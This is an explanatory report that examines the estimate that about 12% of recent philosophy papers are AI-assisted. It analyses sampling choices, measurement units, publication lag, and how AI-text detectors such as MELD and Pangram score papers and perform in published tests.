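# Estimating how much AI-generated text is in philosophy journals

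## The guest post and the question it asked

In November 2026 Max Noichl, a philosopher at Utrecht University, estimated that about 12% of the philosophy published that year involved some help from AI. AI here means large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in reply to a typed request (a prompt). Noichl ran a detector, a program that scores how much a text resembles AI writing, on nearly 12,000 papers published since 2021. The share of AI-like text rose after 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to around 12% in 2026.

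Noichl first reported the figure on his website on 16 November, in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026). Many philosophers will have seen it two days later in *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), a guest post on Daily Nous, a news and discussion site for academic philosophy. Justin Weinberg, who edits the site and teaches at the University of South Carolina, wrote the introduction. In it he passed on Noichl's warning that the figure depends on which detector is used and how strictly it is set. Weinberg himself described AI writing in philosophy articles as "not yet normal", though increasing.

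The subject was already a concern. Three weeks earlier, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) had listed AI-written articles in peer-reviewed journals, AI-written referee reports, and journals flooded with AI-generated submissions. Such incidents show that philosophers use AI in these ways but give little idea of how often. Noichl began with a "nagging feeling" that much of what he was reading had "a distinct AI smell", but he was used to treating philosophy papers as data. For an earlier essay, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, he had collected 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI and used language models to extract the positions each defended or attacked.

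### Three wordings of one claim

In the title of the original post, 12% of philosophy "might be AI-generated". In Weinberg's introduction, a quotation from Noichl has the same 12% involving "some AI assistance". And in the account of the method, which is the same in both versions, Noichl describes a search for text that a model either wrote or merely processed, "in *any form*". A reader could easily take these for three ways of putting one thing. They differ, and an invented example makes the gap plain. Suppose a philosopher drafts this paragraph:

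> I promise my neighbour that I'll water her plants, and then I forget. It rains all week and the plants are fine. I still seem to have wronged her. So harm can't be the only thing that makes breaking a promise wrong.

If the author asks a language model to polish the style, it might change the last sentence to "The wrongness of breaking a promise therefore cannot consist solely in the harm it causes." The sentence is smoother, but the example and the order of thought are still the author's. If the author asks for a paraphrase, the model might write "Someone who agrees to tend a friend's garden and neglects it does the friend an injustice, even if good weather keeps the flowers alive." The argument is roughly the same, but none of the draft's sentences remain. If the author wrote the draft in German and had a model translate it, the model chose every English word, but it chose them to translate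 the author's German words. In generation, the author types "write a paragraph arguing that breaking a promise can be wrong even when it harms nobody", and the model supplies both the example of the neighbour's plants and the rain, and the prose.

AI-generated text, in the strict sense, is text whose wording a language model produced from a prompt, which describes only the last case. AI-assisted text is any text that passed through a language model, which includes all four cases. Noichl's method is meant to detect this wider class, so "some AI assistance" describes its target better than the original post's title does. If the 12% is accurate, the share of philosophy that a model generated is at most 12% and may be much lower. Noichl acknowledges that it "remains tricky" to tell editing, translation and full generation apart.

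Even "some AI assistance" can mislead, in the other direction. A philosopher who asks a chatbot for objections to a thesis and then writes them up by hand has had assistance, but none of it shows in the wording, which is all a detector analyzes. Other texts have been through a model, but hardly anyone would call them AI writing. For example, Noichl disclosed that he had dictated part of the earlier essay to Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and he had another model check the final draft for typos.

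Editors care about these differences. Under the policy of the journal *Ethics*, presenting sentences from an AI tool as one's own is plagiarism. Yet when a reader asked about using ChatGPT to fix an awkward sentence, the editor-in-chief, Douglas Portmore, replied in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025) that "the words are still your own". The Open Library of Humanities' *AI policy* also allows help with phrasing but rules out a main argument generated entirely by AI. The 12% can include both papers that Portmore would allow and papers that he would reject.

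### How a philosophy paper reaches its readers

A philosopher who finishes a paper usually sends it to a journal, where other specialists, called referees, read it and advise the editors on whether to publish it. *Ergo*, one of the journals in Noichl's sample, has a fairly strict version of this process. Under its *Peer Review Policy*, authors remove anything that would identify them, and an area editor (for ancient philosophy, say, or feminist theory) reads the paper. That editor rejects any paper with less than an even chance of acceptance, which is about two thirds of submissions. The rest go to outside referees, and a first-round acceptance needs at least two reports. The area editor and the referees do not know who the author is, the author does not know who they are, and only the managing editors know all the names. Philosophers' Imprint, also in the sample, has a similar process. According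 to its *About* page, two external reviewers usually see a paper, and at least one must recommend it.

This process filters papers much more than it rewrites them. Under *Ergo*'s policy, the job of editors and referees is "to evaluate submissions, not improve them". Referees may ask for revisions and a proofreader may tidy the result, but the published wording is mostly what the author sent in. On the *Submissions* page of Philosophers' Imprint, the editors report a backlog of more than a year, so a paper dated 2026 may well have been written in 2025 or earlier. A count by publication date therefore lags behind how philosophers currently write.

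Many authors also put the paper in a preprint archive, which anyone can read for free. The BJPS (the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*) lets them do this even before they submit. PhilArchive accepts work from all areas of philosophy. It grew out of PhilPapers, which is mainly an index of papers available elsewhere. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who direct both, explained at the launch, in Daily Nous' *PhilArchive*, that the archive vets papers for minimal standards of quality and relevance but does not peer review them. Another archive, PhilSci-Archive, serves the philosophy of science. Its moderators check that a submission is a proper paper on a suitable subject, but its *Archive Policy* disclaims any responsibility for accuracy or quality.

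So an archive holds refereed articles alongside papers that no referee has read or ever will. Since June 2026, PhilSci-Archive has accepted papers only from academics and graduate students, people who already have work in the archive, and newcomers endorsed by someone who does. Its stated reason is a "sharp increase in junk submissions" since language models became easy to use. Noichl likewise found philosophy's preprint servers "increasingly clogged up by AI-generated content". The question in the Daily Nous headline is about journals, though, and a high rate of AI-generated text in what people post to archives would not by itself be much evidence about them.

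### Why the wording matters

In philosophy, the argument on the page is usually the whole work, whereas in many sciences a paper reports something that happened elsewhere, in a laboratory or a survey, and the prose mostly has to be accurate. The Prindle Post (2026) observed that philosophers almost always turn to written texts, especially those that have come through academic channels, to learn which arguments are live and which questions are still open.

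Small changes in wording can then change the substance of an argument. In the draft about the plants, the speaker *forgot*, but in the paraphrase someone *neglects* a friend's garden. Forgetting may be an innocent slip, while neglect suggests a fault, so a critic could now reply that the wrong lies in the carelessness and has nothing to do with promising. An author who skims the new version and approves it may not notice that the model has weakened the argument.

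Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, develops this kind of worry into a general argument in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). He argues that experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not know they have. Approving a finished text uses much less of that expertise than producing one, because it is easy to let an approximate word stand once it is on the page. Readers also have limited time, and expert authorship, like publication in a demanding journal, is some evidence that a text deserves attention. Schwitzgebel thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions partly for this reason. He does not object to every use of language models in philosophical writing.

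Dale E. Miller, in the discussion under the same post, doubted that the argument about readers carries over to journals. Miller wrote that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence that a paper is worth reading that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. Another commenter answered that published papers vary widely in quality even at the top journals, and that the author has usually thought far more deeply about the topic than any referee. That seems right about human authors, but, as Miller pointed out, it helps less when the reader has never heard of the author. A more basic disagreement is about the purpose of a paper's wording. Kenny Easwaran, discussing the *Ethics* policy, suggested that people who see precise wording mainly as a way to convey some further meaning may welcome a tool that offers several versions to choose from. On that view, a high rate of AI-assisted text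 would be no great cause for alarm. Schwitzgebel thinks much depends on how extensive the assistance was, which a single percentage doesn't measure.

### What a detector can count

An AI detector gives a text a score, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which the text counts as AI-assisted. Journal editors faced this choice early. In *AI Generated Content and Academic Journals*, Knoks, Vogel and colleagues (2024) asked other philosophers whether it was problematic to refuse an article solely because a website put the likelihood of AI generation above some threshold, say 90%.

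Wherever the threshold is set, some human-written papers will usually fall above it and some AI-assisted papers below it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 papers were run through a language model.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 papers, 100 are AI-assisted, so the prevalence, the true share of AI-assisted papers, is 10%. The detector flags 90 of those 100 papers, so its detection rate is 90%. It also flags 45 of the 900 human-written papers, so its false positive rate is 5%.

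A real investigator sees only the bottom row. Its 135 flagged papers suggest a rate of 13.5%, which is more than a third too high. One in three flagged papers was written by a human alone. The 5% false positive rate is a share of the human-written papers, which outnumber the others nine to one, but people often take it to mean that one flag in twenty is wrong. If no author had used AI, the detector would still have flagged about 50 papers.

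Suppose the investigator now runs the same detector on the same papers with a higher threshold, and it flags 70 of the AI-assisted papers and 9 of the human-written ones. The count drops to 79, or 7.9%, which is too low.

Prevalence also depends on whether the unit is text or papers. If one paragraph in ten is AI-assisted in every paper, AI-assisted text makes up about 10% of the words but appears in all of the papers. In his chart description, Noichl gives the 12% as "the share of text scoring above the threshold". Neither the title of the post nor Weinberg's introduction specifies the unit, and a casual reader will probably take the figure to mean about one paper in eight.

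Anyone who wants a number of this kind has to work through the same steps, and a choice at any of them can move the answer:

1. Decide which papers to count: journals, archives or both, and from which years.
2. Choose a detector that copes with long academic prose and with recent language models.
3. Set the threshold by running the detector on calibration papers, which are papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and so almost certainly human-written, and seeing how many it flags by mistake.
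4. Run the detector on the remaining papers and count what it flags, by paper or by amount of text.
5. Correct the count for the human-written papers that the detector flags and the AI-assisted ones that it misses.
6. Compare the result with earlier years and with counts from other fields, after checking that those counts measured the same thing.

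## Choosing which papers to count

Noichl took his papers from two journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and two preprint archives, PhilSci-Archive and PhilArchive, all free to read. He considers both journals well respected, and both put everything they publish online. He downloaded papers directly from every source except PhilArchive, for which he used the copy held by CORE, a service that gathers open-access papers from repositories.

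| Source | Type | Papers after filtering | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers' Imprint | Journal | 196 | 0.6% |
| *Ergo* | Journal | 372 | 1.1% |
| PhilSci-Archive | Archive, philosophy of science | 4,723 | 13.4% |
| PhilArchive, through CORE | Archive, all of philosophy | 29,954 | 85.0% |
| Total | | 35,245 | 100% |

Every paper had to date from 2021 or later and contain at least 1,500 words. From PhilArchive, Noichl kept only articles in English of at most 30,000 words. The minimum length and the language limit make sense because detectors are most reliable on English texts that aren't too short. The maximum length removes most books and dissertations, which PhilArchive also accepts. Noichl gives no maximum for PhilSci-Archive, which also accepts book-length manuscripts, so a few of those may have stayed in the sample.

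### What "published philosophy" covers

The chart behind the 12% figure shows "a sample of published philosophy papers" from the full set of 35,245. The sample has 11,954 papers in Noichl's original post and 11,957 in the Daily Nous version. At most 568 of these, just under 5%, can have come from the two journals, so at least 95% must have come from the archives. Even if the sample includes every PhilSci-Archive paper, at least 6,663 papers, more than half, must have come from PhilArchive.

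The sample contains so few journal papers that the overall figure barely depends on how many of them were AI-assisted. For example, if 12% of the archive papers were AI-assisted and the two journals made up 5% of the sample, the overall figure would rise only from 11.4% to 12.6% as the AI-assisted share of journal papers rose from zero to 24%. The journals probably make up a somewhat larger share of the 2026 sample, because CORE's coverage of that year is thin, but we can still learn very little about *Ergo* or *Philosophers' Imprint* from the overall figure.

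This report does not establish how Noichl picked out the published papers in the archives. The archives hold information that would help. *philpapers 260508*, a dataset of PhilPapers records, labels one recent paper a "manuscript" and another, J. Adam Carter's reply to critics, "forthcoming" in the journal *Inquiry*. PhilArchive's *RSS Feeds*, a page of instructions for submitting article details automatically, includes fields for the journal's name and the publication date. PhilSci-Archive keeps separate "publication" records that link posted drafts to the resulting articles or books.

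A rule based on such records would misclassify some papers. If an author posts a manuscript and forgets to update the entry after publication, the rule would miss the paper. A journal's name in a record also doesn't guarantee that referees read the paper or that it is philosophy. PhilArchive's *Content Policy and Code of Conduct* allows work from outside philosophy if it crosses disciplines or would interest philosophers. One page of CORE's PhilPapers collection lists nine items, including a comparison of virtual and augmented reality, a case study of teacher training, and a method for detecting attacks on computer networks. Nine items are far too few to estimate how common such papers are, but some of them may well have appeared in journals that few philosophers have heard of. If authors in those journals use AI more than philosophers do, including their papers would make the estimate too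 high.

The same paper can also appear more than once. When PhilArchive opened, David Chalmers encouraged philosophers of science to post their work there as well as on PhilSci-Archive, and said in the Daily Nous discussion that many already did. A paper published in *Ergo* could also be in both archives. Unless Noichl removed the duplicates, papers by authors who post in several places count two or three times. This could raise or lower the figure, depending on how much those authors use AI, which nobody seems to have measured.

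"Published philosophy" could mean articles in refereed philosophy journals, as the Daily Nous headline suggests, or any archived paper that has been published somewhere. The 12% figure fits the second group much better. Unrefereed manuscripts would be a third group, and there is little reason to expect the same rate in all three.

### A share of papers or a share of text

The 12% could be a share of papers or, as in Noichl's chart description, a share of text. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a detector runs on three papers:

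| Paper | Words | Flagged words | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 9,000 | 500 | 5.6% |
| C | 4,000 | 2,500 | 62.5% |
| All three | 25,000 | 3,000 | 12% |

Across the three papers, 12% of the words are flagged. Two of the papers (67%) contain some flagged text, and one (33%) is mostly flagged. The average of the papers' flagged shares is 23%, which is higher than 12% because the short paper C counts as much as the long paper A. All four numbers are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline about AI in philosophy.

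Real counts can differ even more. Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, ran the commercial detector Pangram on articles in leading American law reviews. According to the summary in Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026), Pangram flagged some text as AI-written in 25 of the 165 articles from 2026 (15.2%). Only nine articles (5.5%) had more than 5% of their words flagged. Across all the articles, Pangram flagged 1.10% of the words. The highest of these percentages is almost fourteen times the lowest, although all three come from the same articles and the same detector.

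Noichl's method fits the chart description. The detector scores every token (a word or part of a word), so it can measure how much of a paper is above the threshold. Most likely, the chart shows that about 12% of the text in the 2026 papers was flagged. This isn't certain, because someone who gave each paper a single score and counted the papers above the threshold might also loosely call the result a share of text.

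If the reading is right, the share of papers with at least some flagged text is probably above 12%. It could equal 12% only if nearly every flagged paper were flagged from beginning to end, or if the flagged papers were unusually long. Counting by words also gives long papers more influence, so one 90,000-word manuscript in PhilSci-Archive would count as much as ten ordinary articles of 9,000 words.

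### Ways the sample could mislead

Philosophers who post their papers may differ from those who don't. Articles in subscription journals can enter Noichl's sample only if somebody has put a copy in an archive, and journals have different rules about archiving. Nicole Wyatt reported in the Daily Nous discussion of PhilArchive's launch that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* had forbidden her to post any version of an accepted paper on PhilPapers. Papers from a journal with such a rule will be scarce in the sample, however much its authors use AI.

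Evidence from other fields suggests that open-access journals and open archives may have higher rates of AI-generated text. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (Price, 2026) presents a study in which AI-assisted writing grew fastest in journals with a large share of open-access papers and in non-English-speaking countries. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) examined economics papers on arXiv, which is open to a wide range of authors, and almost half had at least one flagged passage of 300 words. The share was roughly a quarter among working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose authors are mostly its own affiliates.

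The economics comparison is more useful because it used the same detector and unit for both sources, and one source's figure was still twice the other's. But the two collections also differ in subject matter, and philosophy's archives differ from arXiv. *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo* also reject too many submissions to be typical open-access journals. If self-archiving makes Noichl's figure wrong for journals as a whole, the figure is more likely too high than too low, but the direction of the error is unknown for philosophy.

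The archived text may also differ from what the journal printed. PhilSci-Archive accepts postprints, the versions that authors prepare after refereeing, only if they were published under a Creative Commons licence, so for most articles in subscription journals it will have an earlier draft. If an author used a language model only when revising in response to referees, the AI-assisted text would appear in the journal but not in the archive, and the count would be too low. If the author or a copyeditor rewrote stiff AI prose by hand before publication, the count would be too high. The first case is probably more common, since philosophy journals do little rewriting, but nobody has shown this. A researcher could check by running the same detector on both versions of a few hundred papers.

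The lag between writing and publication has a clearer effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI-assisted text makes up 4% of what philosophers write in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 20% in 2026. Suppose too that 30% of the text published in 2026 dates from 2024, 50% from 2025 and 20% from 2026 itself. The AI-assisted share of the text published in 2026 is then

0.3 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 10.2%,

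about half the rate at which philosophers are currently producing it. For anyone who wants to know what is in this year's journals, 10.2% is the right answer. As a measure of how philosophers write now, it is too low, and it will stay too low for as long as AI use keeps rising. Manuscripts that go straight into an archive have almost no lag, so a gap between archives and journals could partly be a gap between 2026 and 2024.

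Noichl published his results in mid-November, and CORE had only about a third of the records for 2026. If those records come mostly from the early months and AI use rose during the year, his figure is too low for 2026 as a whole.

Missing records also change the mix of sources, which could raise or lower the estimate. In the filtered collection, PhilArchive papers outnumber PhilSci-Archive papers by about six to one. Suppose that 15% of the text in PhilArchive and 5% in PhilSci-Archive is AI-assisted, and that the papers are equally long. The combined rate is then 13.6%. If two thirds of the PhilArchive papers are missing, the ratio falls to two to one and the combined rate to 11.7%, even though AI use has not changed. If the two archives' rates were swapped, the same gap would make AI use appear to rise.

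PhilSci-Archive's restrictions on new authors took effect on 15 June 2026, so papers submitted earlier that year came in under looser rules than later ones. This should matter a good deal for a count of everything in the archive, but much less for a count limited to published papers.

### A sample that would answer the question about journals

The two journals' 568 papers come to about 100 a year, which is too few on their own for a yearly estimate. If 12 papers out of 100 were flagged, the usual 95% margin for chance would run from about 7% to 20%, not counting the detector's own mistakes. With 1,000 papers a year, the margin shrinks to about two percentage points either way. This is a good reason to use the archives, which are the easiest place to find thousands of papers. But a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance, so it would not correct the bias if self-archived papers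 are untypical.

Nyarko started from a list of journals, the main law reviews of 15 highly ranked law schools. As he explains in Reason's *How Often Are Articles in Top Law Reviews Written In Part By AI?* (2026), he collected every article they had published since January 2025. As a baseline, he added their articles from the first five months of 2020, before the release of GPT-3, an early large language model. The 571 articles contained 17.3 million words, which he divided into abstracts, main text and footnotes. His results hold only for elite law reviews, but readers know exactly which publications they describe.

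A philosophy version might take 40 journals, chosen to include general and specialist journals, subscription and open-access journals, and some that are much less selective than *Ergo*. Drawing 25 articles at random from each journal for each year would give 1,000 a year. Since some journals publish ten times as many articles as others, the investigator would have to weight each journal's result by its output to estimate the rate for all articles, which would slightly increase the margin of error. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg 2026) describes a study that sampled in this way. Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang ran a detector on the abstracts of nearly all recent American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering, then checked the abstracts against complete dissertations drawn at random within each field and year.

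The investigator should use the published text, leave out the bibliography, and report both the share of papers with any flagged text and the share of all words that are flagged. The investigator could calibrate on older articles from the same 40 journals. Many journals print the date they received an article, and sorting by that date would remove much of the publication lag.

Editors could also count the papers they rejected. The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, ran Pangram on the papers submitted to it. By February 2026, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review*, most submissions showed at least some AI involvement. Doing the same in philosophy would show how authors write now, and comparing submitted with accepted papers would show how much of the AI-assisted text gets through refereeing.

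Getting the texts is harder than paying to run them through a detector. Noichl puts the price of Pangram at around five dollars a paper, so 1,000 papers would cost about $5,000. But most of the 40 journals would be behind paywalls, and an outside researcher might need the publishers' permission to process their articles in bulk. An open-source detector partly helps, because copyrighted papers can stay on the researcher's own computers.

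## Choosing a detector and how it scores a paper

Noichl ran his papers through MELD, a free detector from researchers at Cornell University. He suspects that the commercial detector Pangram is slightly more accurate, especially on text from the newest language models. Detectors were less dependable in 2023, when a much-cited paper tested 14 of them and concluded that they were "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*.

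### Why detection used to fail

Many older detectors measure how predictable a text is. The simplest kind averages the log probability that a language model assigns to each token in the text (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026). Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so a high average counts as a sign of AI writing.

In the sentence "A valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion", a language model might give "conclusion" a probability of 95% based on the words before it. The natural logarithm of 0.95 is about −0.05. If the last word were "origin", with a probability of 0.01%, the logarithm would be about −9.2. By this measure, the first ending looks far more like AI writing, but any philosopher would have chosen it too. Philosophy contains a lot of careful, conventional prose, which is predictable whoever writes it.

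To build a trained classifier, developers instead collect texts that they know to be human-written or AI-written and adjust the program until its scores separate the two groups. Its scores therefore depend on the texts they chose. One widely used open-source classifier, built on a language model called RoBERTa, was trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model whose prose was much cruder than ChatGPT's.

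*MELD* (Li, Wan et al., 2026), the paper that introduced Noichl's detector, tested several older detectors on text from four recent chatbots. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts. The RoBERTa classifier then caught 1.4% of the AI texts, and Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, caught 0.6%, so both did about as well as flagging 1% of texts at random.

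### What changed

Much of the improvement came from better training examples. Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded Pangram in 2023, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero 2024) describes their method. The company trains a classifier, then looks for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as AI. For each one, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror", an AI text similar in subject and length, and the company retrains the classifier on both. The classifier then has to learn from differences in how the two texts are written.

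Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, a figure that *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists among vendors' marketing claims. Better evidence comes from outside the company. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) tested Pangram, two commercial competitors (GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and the RoBERTa classifier on 1,992 human passages and matching sets written by each of four language models. The human passages were all from before 2020 and included novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés.

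One of their measures was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Suppose three AI texts score 7, 3 and −2, and three human texts score 0, −4 and −6. The AI text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an AI text and a human text, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89 on a scale of 0 to 100. Random guessing gives about 50, and a perfect detector gets 100.

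Pangram's AUROC never fell below 99.79 for any model or type of text. OriginalityAI's lowest score was 98.41 and GPTZero's was 96.00. The RoBERTa classifier's scores ranged from 39.57 to 78.45, and it misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief on the study. Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages. Its worst result on short passages was missing 2% of restaurant reviews by one Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*.

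The study did a lot to restore confidence in detection, but it included no academic papers, and every passage was either wholly human or wholly AI. Its poor result for open-source detection came from one outdated classifier, so we can infer little about MELD from it. Jabarian and Imas expected an "arms race" that would soon change the results.

A detector can also have a passable AUROC but miss most AI texts at a strict threshold. In the May version of Li and colleagues' paper, the RoBERTa classifier that caught 1.4% of AI texts had an AUROC of 71.7. It ranked AI texts above human ones fairly often, but hardly ever above the highest-scoring human texts, where a strict threshold has to be set.

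Three tests from 2026 give more current evidence on Pangram. Epoch AI, a research institute, used passages of about 500 words, a third of them scientific. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used abstracts from the science journal PNAS. In that test, 23 language models reduced each abstract to its key points and wrote it up again. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) combined 24 public datasets. Emi, now Pangram's chief technology officer, co-wrote that last paper.

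| Test | Pangram version | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, plain requests | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI, harder AI texts | 3.3.2 | same human texts | 30 of 297 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Desai and colleagues, fully AI texts | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |

Pangram almost never flagged human writing in any of these tests, but the share of AI text it missed varied greatly. Of the 30 passages it missed in Epoch AI's harder set, 25 were scientific writing. Nakajima and Mizuno had AI models rewrite abstracts, keeping the author's ideas but replacing the wording. These rewrites are probably closer to what many philosophers produce with AI than text generated from a one-line request. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer,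 a model from Meta.

Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors to find out why new models cause problems for detection. A detector trained on a given model's rewrites caught nearly all of them. Detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 models, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. A detector can therefore work well for a year and then fail on a single new release, which is a serious problem for tracking AI use over time.

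### How MELD scores a paper

MELD is a trained classifier too. The version that Li and colleagues described in September 2026 first removes formatting differences and splits the text into tokens. It then passes the tokens through Ettin-1B, a language model with roughly a billion parameters. Ettin-1B converts each token into a list of 1,792 numbers that reflect the token and the text on both sides of it, so the same word gets different numbers in different sentences.

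A small extra layer reduces the 1,792 numbers to 48. These are the token's coordinates in what Li and colleagues call a style space, much as two numbers give a town's position on a map. Training arranges the space so that tokens from human and AI writing tend to end up in different regions.

The space also contains 15 reference points, made up of eight anchors for human writing and one centre for each of seven AI families. The families are GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and a mixed group for everything else. Human writing has several anchors because people write in many styles. When Li and colleagues replaced the eight anchors with one, without retraining, the share of human calibration texts scoring above zero rose from 0.8% to 100%.

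To score a token, MELD compares its squared distance from each family's centre with its squared distance from the nearest human anchor. Suppose the squared distance is 9 to the nearest human anchor, 4 to the Claude centre, 6 to the GPT centre and 14 to each of the other five. Leaving out a scaling factor and a small adjustment for each family, the token's score is 9 − 4 = 5 for Claude, 9 − 6 = 3 for GPT and 9 − 14 = −5 for the rest. MELD limits each family's score to between −30 and 30, so that no single token can dominate, and combines the seven into one:

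ln(e⁵ + e³ + 5e⁻⁵) ≈ 5.1

The result is always close to the highest family score, and slightly higher if several families fit. This token looks like AI writing, most likely Claude's.

A document's score is the average of the highest 25% of its token scores, so only the top three count in a 12-token text. The scores below are invented for two short texts that are identical except for an AI-written stretch in the middle of the second.

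| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | −6 | −5 | −7 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −8 | −5 | −6 | −7 | −5 | −6 |
| Tokens 7–9 by AI | −6 | −5 | −7 | −4 | −6 | −5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | −7 | −5 | −6 |

The human text's three highest scores are −4, −5 and −5, so its document score is their average, −4.7. The mixed text's three highest are 8, 7 and 6, so its document score is 7. Zero is a realistic threshold because so few of Li and colleagues' human calibration texts scored above it. The mixed text is far above that threshold, even though a human wrote three quarters of it. A plain average of its 12 scores would have been −2.5, which is below the threshold.

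The rule is meant to stop human text from diluting the score of a short AI-written passage. Its benefit seems modest, since switching to a plain average lowered the AUROC by only 1.3 points on documents that were 10% AI text. The rule also has a drawback for estimating how much of a paper is AI-assisted. If a model had written the other nine tokens too, and none of them scored above 6, the document score would still be 7.

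A philosophy paper of 8,000 words has roughly 10,000 tokens, so its highest-scoring quarter is 2,500 tokens. Suppose a language model wrote a stretch of 1,200 tokens, 12% of the paper, each scoring 7. The other 1,300 tokens in the top quarter are the highest-scoring human tokens, at −4 each. The document score is (1,200 × 7 − 1,300 × 4) / 2,500, or about 1.3, which is over the threshold.

Papers this long also require a choice about how to split them, because Ettin-1B can take in at most 8,192 tokens at once. Li and colleagues usually scored texts in windows of 2,048 tokens, so the example paper would need five. If the AI-written stretch falls inside one window and each window gets its own score, one window in five is flagged, or about 20% of the text. The same paper could therefore count as 12% AI-assisted by token, 20% by window or 100% by document.

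If Noichl's 12% is a share of text, as seems likely, the token scores are more relevant than the document score. MELD can use them to divide a paper into human and AI stretches, with a penalty for each switch so that one odd word doesn't become its own stretch. But Li and colleagues trained MELD with labels on whole documents, without marking which parts of a mixed text were AI-written, and their test on mixed documents used document scores. Training also rewards high scores on only a quarter of the tokens in an AI text. The others may score lower, so counting high-scoring tokens could easily understate how much of a paper is AI-assisted.

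### How well MELD did in tests

MELD was trained on about 10.3 million examples, including 1.25 million AI rewrites of passages from pre-2021 scientific papers, each paired with the original. The rewrites range from light copy-editing to expansion and keep the original equations and citations, so MELD can't rely on topic to tell AI text from human text. GPT models produced about 2.6 million of the AI examples and Claude models only about 66,000, but in the developers' own tests MELD did as well on Claude text as on text from the other model families.

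RAID, a public benchmark, was the broadest test. Its human texts include research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) points out that its AI texts come from comparatively old models. Some of the AI texts have been altered to mislead detectors. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, MELD caught 99.2% of the AI texts, and the next best open-source detector caught 88.2%. Among commercial detectors, Grammarly's caught 98.2% and GPTZero's caught 92.9%. Pangram was not in the comparison.

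Because RAID's models are old, Li and colleagues built a newer test, MELD-eval. It contains 7,862 human texts and 31,448 texts by four chatbots from 2025 and 2026, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. MELD had not trained on output from these four models, and it caught 99.7% of their texts at a 1% false positive rate. Noichl cites this number in support of his choice. The result is good, but the test had small, cheap models write texts of at most about 500 words, including recipes and poems, from a topic or an opening, and few philosophers will have used AI that way.

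A test with two DeepSeek models comes closer. MELD's training data contained nothing from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Each model produced 1,600 versions of passages from scientific papers, following the same range of instructions as in the training data, from polishing to writing a new section. MELD caught 98.0% of one model's texts and 98.3% of the other's.

MELD may not reach 98% on philosophy papers, for two reasons. First, it attributed most of the DeepSeek texts to GPT, which suggests that DeepSeek's style was not very new to it. Texts from a model with an unfamiliar style might go undetected much more often, as Muse-Glimmer's did with Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors. Second, Li and colleagues discarded rewrites that were nearly identical to the original, which is sensible for training because such texts are still essentially human. But a paper in which ChatGPT fixed a few sentences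 counts as AI-assisted in Noichl's broad sense, and MELD would probably miss it.

MELD did worst on the test that matters most for philosophy. Its AUROC was only 81.8 on Beemo, a collection of AI texts that experts had edited. This means that when a human text was paired with an edited AI text, MELD rated the human text as more likely to be AI nearly one time in five. Three other detectors did worse, with AUROCs between 51 and 69. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because Beemo's labels can count lightly edited AI text as human. Even so, a philosopher who generates a draft and cares about its wording will edit it, perhaps heavily, and a count based on MELD is likely to miss papers written this way.

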